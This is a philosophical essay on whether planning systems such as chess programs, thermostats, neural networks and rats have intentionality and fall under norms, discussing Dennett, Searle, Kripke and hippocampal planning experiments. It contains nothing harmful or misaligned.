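# Does Any System That Can Plan Have Intentionality and Normativity, Whatever It Is Made Of?

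## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something. Normativity is the existence of a standard by which something counts as correct or mistaken, successful or failed, required or forbidden. Beliefs have both. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and it is mistaken if the sky is clear. Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, and he held that only mental phenomena have it and that nothing physical has anything like it. Some philosophers now think the right physical organisation is enough. On their view, any system that can plan has states that are about things, and standards it can meet or fail, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or anything else.

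For example, a woman at her desk decides at four in the afternoon to make leek soup for dinner. She believes there are leeks in the fridge but remembers that she has no cream, so she decides to stop on the way home at the shop, which shuts at eight. She writes "cream" on an envelope.

Her decision to buy cream is an intention, and it is about cream. Her belief about the leeks is also about something, but it isn't an intention to do anything. People are misled by the similarity between the words "intention" and "intentionality". Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, describes intentions as "examples of intentionality, and nothing more", on a level with beliefs and desires. A state can also be about something that doesn't exist. One can love Anna Karenina, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, although Cleopatra cannot kiss a Caesar who isn't there. Similarly,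 the soup she plans to make does not exist at four o'clock, and it never will if the shop shuts early.

The word on the envelope is also about cream, but only because she and other readers of English take it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and Speaks also finds it in maps and fuel gauges. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right, as her belief seems to. Not everyone accepts the division (see *Against Derived Intentionality*), but most of the dispute about planning machines is over whether their states have original intentionality. Nobody doubts that a computer's states can be about things in the way the word on the envelope is.

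### Planning, reflex and habit

Planning means choosing present actions by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for deciding whether a game-playing neural network plans. The agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The cook meets all three. She thought of going home first, saw that the shop would be shut by the time she got back, and dropped the idea. A system that formed and evaluated plans would fail the third condition if they had no influence on its actions.

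The definition doesn't specify how the system makes its predictions. The system doesn't need a separate working model of its surroundings. It also doesn't need to search through options one at a time. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a network that could instead settle on a whole sequence of actions together, with a separate representation for each future moment.

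A reflex is different because it involves no looking ahead. When a doctor taps the knee, the leg kicks whether or not kicking is a good idea. Wong reports in *Interrogating artificial agency* that physiologists make the same distinction, between flexible, goal-directed behaviour of the whole organism and inflexible response.

Habit is harder to tell apart from planning. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes how psychologists distinguish the two. A system under goal-directed control represents how valuable various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes, and it combines the two to choose. A system under habitual control has learned only that certain actions tend to work out well in certain situations. Someone who turns left at the shop every evening out of habit will do so even on an evening when she needs nothing, while a planner won't. On most evenings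 they behave alike, which is why *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* treats distinguishing planning from behavior that resembles it as a central difficulty for brain research.

### Four grades of norm

The dinner plan can go wrong in several ways. There may be no leeks in the fridge, in which case her belief is incorrect because it misrepresents what is there. Or she may scorch the leeks, in which case her action fails to achieve its aim.

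A third kind of fault doesn't depend on bad luck. She intends to make the soup, believes she cannot make it without cream, and never forms an intention to get any. Each of these states might be fine alone, but together they violate means-end coherence, the requirement that someone who intends an end also intend the means they believe necessary. Such requirements are central to Michael Bratman's theory of intention. If she has promised her neighbour a bowl, dropping the plan may wrong the neighbour even if her states are coherent.

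Norms come in four grades: correctness of a representation, success of an action, rational requirements on plans, and moral or social obligation. A system might be subject to the lower grades without being subject to the higher ones, and much confusion comes from inferring that a higher grade applies from an argument that establishes only a lower one.

Norms at every grade also raise a question about force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* observes that chess players have a reason to castle early and that etiquette supplies reasons too, yet these seem to lack the claim on our attention that loyalty to a friend has. Chess strategy and etiquette supply at least a standard of correctness, a condition that a state or act can meet or miss whether or not anyone has reason to meet it. An authoritative norm gives the agent a real reason to comply. False beliefs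 and burnt leeks clearly miss standards of correctness, while moral obligations purport to have authority. Rational requirements are harder to classify. A burglar who intends to reach an upstairs window and believes he needs a ladder is incoherent if he does not intend to fetch one, but it is not obvious that he has any real reason to fetch it.

### The argument

The words "whatever it is made of" come from functionalism, the view that a state's causal role, not its material, makes it the mental state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately crude example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire to be rid of the state. In humans, some neural activity plays that role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, then on this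 view the Martian is in pain. Philosophers call such a state multiply realisable, meaning that different materials can play its role, just as anything that pumps blood round a living body in the right way is a heart.

Functionalists have to decide how finely to describe the functional roles. If the description is too loose, the economy of Bolivia might count as having a mind, to use Ned Block's example, and if it is too exact, only creatures very like humans qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* summarises a different objection from Jaegwon Kim, who argues that physicalists who accept multiple realisability must either deny that mental types make a causal difference or identify them with physical types after all. The claim about planning needs less from functionalism than a complete theory of mind would, because it does not cover what pain feels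 like or how red looks, where many critics think functionalism is weakest.

With that in place the argument runs as follows.

1. A system plans when it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.
2. Outcomes that have not happened cannot affect the choice themselves, so the system needs present states that stand for them.
3. States that stand for outcomes can be wrong about them.
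4. Plans that rest on such states can fail when the system acts on them, and can conflict with each other or with what the system takes to be true.
5. A system's organisation, and not its material, settles whether it has states of this kind, and so whether it can be wrong, fail or fall into conflict.
6. Therefore any system with the right organisation has intentionality and falls under standards, in whatever material.

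Step 2 is better supported than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes philosophers who hold that some or even all agency needs no internal representations. They have the stronger case when a creature is responding to what is in front of it. But a planner compares possible outcomes, at most one of which will occur, and it is hard to see how it could do that without representing them internally.

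If the argument works, it shows that planning is sufficient for intentionality and for some norms, but not that it is necessary, and people confuse the two claims. A creature that has never planned anything might still mistake a shadow for a predator, and finding one would not refute the argument. A counterexample would have to be a system that plans but whose states are about nothing, or one that plans but to which no standard applies.

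*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) helps to show how much a planner already has. It lists seven capacities that an agent can have to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Expectation combines representation with goals to assign expected values to the available behaviours. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, counts as a modest agent even though it cannot plan.

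Representation comes first on that list, well before planning. Self-regulation in light of norms is not among the seven. Chai and Railton put it in a further group that belongs to more sophisticated agents, along with self-reflection and an understanding of other minds. This suggests that a planner must already have aboutness but could lack the ability to guide itself by norms. Learning may be a middle case, though. They define it as detecting a mismatch between expectation and outcome and revising the expectation, so a system that learns uses its errors as well as making ones that an onlooker could point out.

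Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and "intentionality". By "intentionality" Dung means acting for reasons, which takes beliefs and, at least in humans, often the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. The last four dimensions presuppose minimal goal-directedness but are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system could score high on planning and low on acting for reasons. This doesn't affect the six steps, which concern intentionality in the sense of aboutness, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a full set of rational requirements from planning alone.

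Dung also defines planning more loosely than Bush and colleagues do. Dung counts any learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an outcome has because it leads to something desired later, as a minimal case. Systems trained by trial and error to maximize total reward have this sensitivity. But a creature that acted purely from habit could acquire it without any state that stood for a future outcome. Step 2 would not apply to that creature, so the argument needs the stricter definition.

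### Where critics attack it

Step 5 is the most disputed, because philosophers do not agree on what gives a state its content. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there could be organised inside exactly as someone here is, yet many philosophers think her thoughts would be about that liquid and not about water. If so, internal organisation alone does not determine what a state is about. This is only a limited problem for step 5, because the difference comes from the thinkers' surroundings and not from what they are made of. A functionalist can widen the causal role to include those surroundings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism calls a "long-arm" theory.

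Other theories of content pose a bigger problem for the claim. Speaks lists several, on which a state is about whatever would cause it in ideal conditions, whatever it correlated with while the system was learning, or whatever it has the biological function of indicating. The last belongs to teleosemantics, which explains content by what a state is supposed to do, usually as a matter of history. On this view, two systems with identical organisation could differ in whether their states are about anything. John Searle used his Chinese room argument to deny that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. Dung replies to doubts about material that it would be implausible to deny agency to a machine that matched a human in behaviour and function. This is a fair appeal to intuition, but it will not persuade Searle, who rejects that intuition. Dung also allows that investigation might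 show that agency depends on origin or material.

A separate problem is that steps 3 and 4 supply standards but no obvious reasons to meet them. Donald Davidson and John McDowell raised a deeper objection. They thought that to say someone believes or intends something is to show how her behaviour makes sense by the ideals of good reasoning, and that no description of causes can do this. Functionalists have two main replies, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Some say the supposed ideals are only idealisations, like Boyle's law for gases, and describe what people would do in ideal conditions. Others accept the norms and say that causal relations among beliefs and desires need only mirror them roughly. Either reply might rescue the idea that a machine has beliefs and plans, but this would still leave unexplained why the machine, or anyone, ought to be coherent.

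It also matters whose standard a plan is judged by. If the word on the envelope is a mistake because there was already cream in the fridge, the mistake is the cook's and not the envelope's. A critic can say the same of any planner that somebody built. Chai and Railton grant that humans still set most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems have some freedom in choosing sub-goals and executing plans, but they deny that agency as such requires goals from outside. Wong discusses the view that machine agency is parasitic on human agency and answers that a parasitic agent would still act. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whose standard applies. Suppose a passenger in a driverless taxi types the wrong address and the car plans a faultless route to it. The car arrives at the typed address, miles from where the passenger wanted to be. A defender of the claim has to show that this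 arrival is a success for the car, and not just something that a person could choose to call one.

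## A chess computer: who decides what it is trying to do

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a chess computer is playing chess. If it is, the rules determine what counts as winning, so the computer seems not to need a person to judge whether it has succeeded, the way a passenger can tell when a driverless taxi has gone to the wrong address.

### How the program picks a move

A classical chess program, written before neural networks took over part of the work, stores the position as a list of which piece stands on which square. It uses the list to work out every legal move. For each move it makes a new list of where the pieces would then stand, works out every legal reply, and so on down a branching tree. A typical position allows about thirty-five moves, so the program has more than a thousand positions to consider after one move by each side and about one and a half million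 after two. The tree is too large for any program to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, mostly by counting material: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, and nine for a queen.

Suppose the program has White and is choosing between two moves, looking ahead only as far as Black's reply. White can take a pawn with the queen. If Black then takes the queen, White has won one point and lost nine, for a score of −8. If Black fails to notice, White is simply a pawn up, at +1. Alternatively, White can take a knight with a bishop. Black can take the bishop back, which makes the score 0, or leave it alone, which makes it +3. The program assumes that Black will choose whatever is worst for White, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best:

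max( min(−8, +1), min(0, +3) ) = max(−8, 0) = 0

So the program takes the knight. Programmers call this procedure minimax, and it counts as planning even by the strict definition. The program's lists represent positions that have not occurred, most of which never will. Its evaluations can also be wrong. If taking the knight lets Black trap White's queen one move beyond where the program stopped looking, the score of 0 was wrong.

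Now suppose the programmer types a minus sign in front of the scoring rule. The four outcomes score +8, −1, 0 and −3. The worst outcome is now −1 if the queen captures and −3 if the bishop does, so the program takes the pawn with its queen and loses the queen. This is a terrible move in chess, but in losing chess, where the first player to run out of pieces wins, giving away the queen is often a good idea. Has the machine played chess badly, or a loose version of losing chess rather well? A programmer who made a typing error and a programmer who wanted a partner for losing chess could end up with the same code on the same computer.

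### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett (1971) approached the question from the position of an opponent trying to guess the computer's next move. In *Intentional Systems*, he described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move by tracing the currents through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody would attempt it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. An opponent who takes the design stance knows the program and works out what it will do, assuming that every part does its job. She can ignore what the parts are made of, but her prediction fails if one of them breaks. An opponent who takes the intentional stance asks what information the machine has and what its goals are, then predicts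 that it will make the most rational move. She doesn't need to know the physics or the program, but she assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good.

In 1971 Dennett thought a human player's best hope against the strongest programs was to work out the best move and expect the program to make it. The programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the code. This method no longer works move by move, because anyone who could reliably find a top program's best move could play as well as the program, and no human can. We can still predict that the program will win, and that it won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it.

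Dennett pointed out that the strategy succeeds regardless of what the machine is made of or where it came from. In 1971 he claimed only that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them, so his claim is weaker than the substrate independence it resembles. He thought the decision to ascribe them was pragmatic, and wrote that anyone can decline to take the intentional stance "and accept its checkmates."

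Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, that anything whose behaviour is reliably and voluminously predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, whether something has beliefs is an objective fact that isn't up to the observer, although only someone who adopts the strategy can pick those beliefs out. Dennett compared this to astrology. If some people's lives really did follow their horoscopes, that would be a fact about those people, and we could call them astrological systems. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, but there are plenty of intentional systems.

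Dennett's view implies that the machine with the minus sign is playing losing chess competently, whatever the programmer meant, and that the only mistake was the programmer's. This is because you can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to get rid of its pieces, whereas you will be wrong in game after game if you assume that it wants to win. But if a machine drops its queen once in a hundred well-played games, you can still predict nearly everything it does by assuming that it wants to win, so the move counts as a lapse.

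Dennett argues that goals are more than a convenience for predictors who can't do the physics. He was answering a version of an objection from Robert Nozick. In his example, Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of particles. A Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up some wine, as he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation and cannot understand how the human did it with so little. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed something real, since the bottle would have arrived even if the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop. In the same way, a Martian could trace every current in two chess computers from different makers and never notice that both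 will move a queen when a pawn attacks it.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what sort of reality this is. Engineers rely on centres of gravity, though nobody will find one by cutting an object open. Dennett contrasted them with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. A thousand games take many pages to list, but "it plays strong chess" conveys much of what is in them. Short descriptions usually get some details wrong, and people can reasonably differ over how much error to accept for brevity. Dennett conceded that two quite different accounts of someone's beliefs might therefore do equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

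Some sympathetic readers wanted changes to the theory. Stich, in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, thought much of it was close to true but wanted to drop its "infatuation with idealized rationality". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), asked why, if agency is just predictability from the intentional stance, we should expect a system that has been predictable so far to remain so in new situations. For a chess program, the reason is its search procedure. Minimax will protect the queen in positions nobody has ever seen because it calculates what would happen to the queen. A machine that only looked up good moves in a vast table would seem just as purposeful until the game reached a position that wasn't in the table. Whether a system actually plans therefore matters for prediction as well as for philosophy.

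### Beliefs in a thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett also applied the strategy to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. The ascription met his criteria because the beliefs are consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. McCarthy admitted that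 nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he saw some benefit in doing so, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

McCarthy also found this way of talking useful for repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold, but a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. He then asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because we are entitled, in our language, to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. He thus acknowledges that the standard comes from people. The parts still obey physics with the wires cut, and they make up something broken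 only because people classify them as a heating control.

Dennett accepted thermostats as a limiting case of belief because he saw no point at which real belief begins. A simple thermostat's states are hardly about rooms, since the same device would regulate a fish tank if it were connected to the tank's heater, without any internal change. If it had more senses, more ways of acting and more information about its surroundings, it could do its job in fewer places. Its states would then be more definitely about one thing, because they would fit little else. On this scale a chess computer is well above a thermostat, since very little apart from chess has the structure of chess. It is still far below a mouse, and Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial".

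*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition, which requires that attributing a desire bring together facts that would otherwise look unrelated. An animal that wants food passes, because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. A thermostat fails, because the same simple mechanism operates every time it closes the switch. The chess computer passes if the alternative explanation must describe electrical currents, because countless different patterns of current end with the queen in safety. Whether it passes is less clear if the alternative can be a page of code, because minimax is also a single mechanism.

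### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle thought that any theory implying that thermostats have beliefs must be false. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that if "the hunk of metal on the wall" has them too, then minds are everywhere and we have learned nothing about what makes them special. He thought we talk as if tools had beliefs only because they are extensions of our own purposes.

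*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. If a story was about a man who got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, a program of this kind could answer that he did not eat it, although this was not stated in the story. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

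Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (general information about restaurants, for example), the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so quickly, and the rules are so good, that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally competent, but he understands the English and not the Chinese. He has done everything a computer does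 when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be what gives anyone understanding.

Searle concluded that programs have syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their shape, and that syntax can't supply semantics, meaning what the symbols are about. He thought that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users, so it is derived, like that of the word "cream" on an envelope. If Searle were given strings of numbers and minimax written out as arithmetic, he could beat a grandmaster at chess, slowly, without knowing that he was playing a game. On his view, the minus sign is no puzzle, because nothing in the machine is about queens until a person interprets it that way.

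The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rule book and the scraps of paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders might say that the man now contains a second subsystem that does understand. Searle replies that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, while the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants. He adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might turn out to understand things too.

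This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people have access to everything that goes on inside them, which is false of much of what brains do. For example, parts of the visual system work out how far away a cup is by comparing the images from the two eyes, but the person reaching for the cup doesn't know how this is done. So the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it. Searle's stronger objection is that his opponents have given no independent reason to think that something in him does.

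According to the robot reply, the room's symbols mean nothing because the room is cut off from the world. If the computer were put in a robot, with a camera to see with and arms to hammer nails, its symbols would mean something. Searle remarked that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. His argument again depends on what the man inside knows, which may be the wrong thing to examine. The concession is more important. If a program about restaurants lacks anything, it is plausibly a causal connection with restaurants.

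Unlike a hamburger, which a computer may never have had any contact with, a bishop is anything that plays the part of a bishop in a game of chess. People play with bottle tops, and strong players can play without a board by calling out moves. Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, yet a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A number in the computer's memory could therefore be a bishop, without a camera to connect it to one. That follows only if the game is chess, however, which the minus sign put in doubt.

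Searle allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have intentionality, and that a man-made machine might too, if it duplicated the causal powers of the brain. He compared the question of whether other materials could produce intentionality to the question of whether some chemistry other than that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he denied that having the right program could be enough. He never said which causal powers matter, so we can't use his view to tell whether a new kind of machine has them.

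### Kripke's machine that fell from the sky

Saul Kripke found a difficulty that remains however much contact computers have with the world. He put it in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures two years later. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript.

What makes it true that a calculator is multiplying? It can't give the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is finite and most numbers won't fit. Perhaps it is multiplying because it runs a program for multiplication, which, as an abstract object, covers every number. But any physical machine occasionally slips and eventually wears out, so its behavior won't match that program exactly, and it will match other programs equally well. Burgess defines "nultiplication", which gives the product when the numbers are smaller than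 some N and zero otherwise, where N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever do anything that distinguishes multiplication from nultiplication.

Saying that the machine would give the product if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle what it is computing, because "malfunctioning" means not doing what the machine is supposed to do. Kripke's central point is that this is not a physical property. We can use physics to predict that a chip will put out a zero when it overheats, but whether the zero is an error depends on which program we take the chip to be running. We rarely notice this because somebody designed our calculators and we know roughly what they had in mind. If a calculator had fallen from the sky, Kripke thought, nothing about it would determine which of its outputs were malfunctions.

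Suppose a chess program stores its scores in tenths of a pawn, in a single byte that can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127. A lead of thirteen pawns should be stored as 130, but this doesn't fit, so the value wraps round to −126, as if White were nearly thirteen pawns behind. The program therefore avoids large leads and will give up a rook to keep its advantage down. The programmer would call this an overflow bug, but the moves fit just as well with flawless play at a game we could call modest chess, in which one should never get more than 12.7 pawns ahead. Dennett's approach doesn't clearly settle which description is right, because modest chess predicts more of the moves but chess with an occasional blunder is simpler.

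We can always ask a computer's programmer what it is meant to do, but nobody programmed the brain, which is why the argument threatens functionalism about people. Brains misremember, tire and add up wrongly. If the physical facts do not determine what counts as an error in a calculator, it is hard to see how they could in a brain. Applied to planners, the argument would mean that a system's organisation settles what it does but not what it would be wrong for it to do. It would also threaten functionalism where most people think it is strong. Kim, for example, thought that functional definitions fail for pain but succeed for belief and desire, and *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* uses Kripke to argue that they fail for belief and desire too. Burgess follows the argument for theories that liken the mind to a program but says he cannot see how it carries over to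 theories framed only in terms of causal roles.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, gave the main dispositionalist reply, that facts about what a machine would do are enough to fix what it computes. His example was a wire that passes electrical pulses from one end to the other, so that three pulses in means three pulses out. Stabler said that a system computes a function f if there are ways of reading its input and output states as numbers, In and Out, such that physical laws guarantee the following: in suitable circumstances, and if normal operating conditions last long enough, an input sequence i leads to an output sequence o with

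Out(o) = f(In(i)).

By this test the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses the wire example to argue against the person who devised it. Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses and puts out nothing if it gets more. Then it also fits "quidentity", a function that matches identity up to ten and gives zero above that. On a planet where everyone used quidentity, engineers would call the wire faultless. Following Jeff Buechner, Ramos-Díaz argues that it is circular to say the wire would compute identity under normal conditions, because what counts as normal depends on which function the wire is supposed to compute. He concludes that no physical facts could settle which function that is, and that since people do follow definite rules, human reasoning must go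 beyond the physical.

A dispositionalist can avoid the circle by describing normal conditions in physical terms, such as a certain voltage and temperature. But the wire still stops at ten and the byte still overflows at that voltage and temperature. The machine would then count as playing modest chess perfectly, and the bug would no longer be a mistake.

A more promising version, which borrows an idea from Jerry Fodor's theory of content, compares how the machine's tendencies depend on one another. If the program had two bytes for its scores, it would stop handing back rooks and otherwise play as before. No similar change would stop it playing chess but leave it avoiding big leads. So its avoidance of big leads depends on its tendency to play chess and not the other way round, and this would be true even if nobody had designed the machine. Kripke could still ask why the more basic tendency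 should be the standard for judging the other. But Ramos-Díaz assumes that the physical facts fit both descriptions equally well, and in this case they don't.

The same method helps with the queen that Black trapped just beyond the program's search horizon. With more time and the same scoring rule, the program would have rejected the capture, so in a sense it made a mistake by its own standard. The method doesn't help with the minus sign. Adding the sign turns chess into losing chess, removing it reverses the change, and neither tendency is more basic. If the program with the minus sign is making a mistake at all, it is only because the programmer wanted something else.

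Other philosophers look for a standard without a designer in a history of selection or learning. David Lewis and his followers held instead that some functions are more natural than others, independently of human interests, so even a rough performance can pick out the natural one. Burgess says he can answer this only with an incredulous stare.

A standard is not unreal just because a designer set it. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker argues that being a telephone is a real property, that it includes having an intended function, and that a telephone's malfunctions are therefore as real as the telephone. This seems right, because a line going dead is more than a change in our concepts. But a malfunction can be real without being a failure by any standard of the telephone's own, and the argument doesn't settle whether designed goals are arbitrary.

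### Goals and frames of reference

If neither the physics nor the designer settles what a chess computer is trying to do, there may be no single answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

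We could draw the boundary of a chess computer around the program alone, or include the stored library of openings it consults or the assistant who moves its pieces. Whether the computer is the source of its moves depends on which causes we include in our model. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as adapting. It plays different moves in different positions, but a program with no randomness always plays the same move in the same position.

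Goals are the hardest condition. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have shown mathematically that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such answers, they have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

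Depending on a frame does not by itself make a goal unreal. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. But frames are less well defined for agency than for motion. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave even the definition of a frame to future work and say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible.

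The word "arbitrary" is also stronger than their argument supports. A reward of zero fits every possible game of chess, so attributing it to the machine doesn't help anyone predict a single move. Likewise, attributing a goal to the rock doesn't improve on predictions made from gravity alone. But someone told that the machine is trying to win can predict a lot, which gives us a reason other than taste to prefer that frame. Abel and colleagues themselves mention Dennett's test of usefulness as one way to choose. Once we exclude the frames that don't help with prediction, the remaining disagreements are more like the one between chess with a bug and modest chess, where the two descriptions agree about nearly every move.

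A judgement can be relative to a theory and still be correct. In McCarthy's example, two skiing instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other says his weight was on the wrong ski. They watch a film and agree that it was the knees. Their verdict makes sense only within a rough theory of skiing that both accept, and neither could restate it as a claim about every particle on the slope, but within that theory one of them was right. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy says the same of belief, and objects to a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a definition for every possible state of the world and rejects the concept when nobody can provide one.

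The argument from frames applies to every system with inputs and outputs, so it can't show that the computer's goals are less real than its opponent's. Any difference has to come from what is inside them. Suppose the opponent blunders away her queen and someone suggests that she was really playing losing chess. She remembers sitting down to play chess, she is annoyed, and she would take the move back if she could. Kripke would ask what makes those states mean what we think they mean, but they all still count against the suggestion. In a classical program, only the scoring rule bears on what the machine is trying to do, so if someone puts a minus sign in front of it, no other state in the machine conflicts with the change.

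## A rat and a puzzle-solving network: how plans are represented inside a planner

Programmers wrote every list and rule in a classical chess program, so nobody had to discover how it picks a move. Rats and trained neural networks are harder to understand. Evolution and experience shaped the rat's brain. Engineers choose a network's layout and the rewards for good performance, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside it. To find out if either one plans, researchers have to look inside and apply the same test to neurons as to silicon. They check whether the system has internal states that stand for outcomes that haven't happened, and whether those states guide what it does.

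### Rats at a fork

The psychologist Edward Tolman spent much of the 1930s and 1940s arguing that a rat in a maze learns more than a sequence of turns. In an experiment he published with Charles Honzik in 1930, some rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding any food. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end, and almost at once these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout without being rewarded. Tolman called what they had learned a cognitive map.

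He was also interested in how rats stop at a fork and look down one arm and then the other before choosing, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a rat is weighing up the two options, as it appears to be, or dithering between two competing habits.

Researchers can now look for the options themselves. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording enough of them, researchers can work out where the rat is, though sometimes the decoded position is somewhere else. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal*, found that when rats paused at a fork, the decoded position moved ahead of the animal, first down one arm and then down the other. The review *Hippocampal Sequences During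 Exploration* describes the same alternation at choice points. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity representing two upcoming paths can alternate regularly at 8 Hz. Some of this activity therefore represents a path the rat doesn't take.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put rats in an open arena two metres square instead of a maze. The arena had 36 wells, any of which could supply liquid chocolate. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate in a well it couldn't predict. It could then get more from a home well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. The researchers recorded up to 250 place cells at a time in four rats.

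While the rats stood still, the cells often fired in bursts lasting about a tenth of a second, and the decoded position traced a path, sometimes nearly two metres long, across the arena. The researchers found 2,028 of these paths. Those that began away from the home well were more likely to end there than anywhere else. They also lay closer to the route the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken.

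Pfeiffer and Foster could rule out several simpler explanations. The rats had spent more time in some other parts of the arena than at the home well, but those parts did not show up unusually often in the bursts. For the first nineteen trials of each day, the rat returned home from a different well each time, so it couldn't be replaying an earlier trip between the same two points. The bursts still matched the path it was about to take. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the bursts matched that path instead, and the home well featured less in them.

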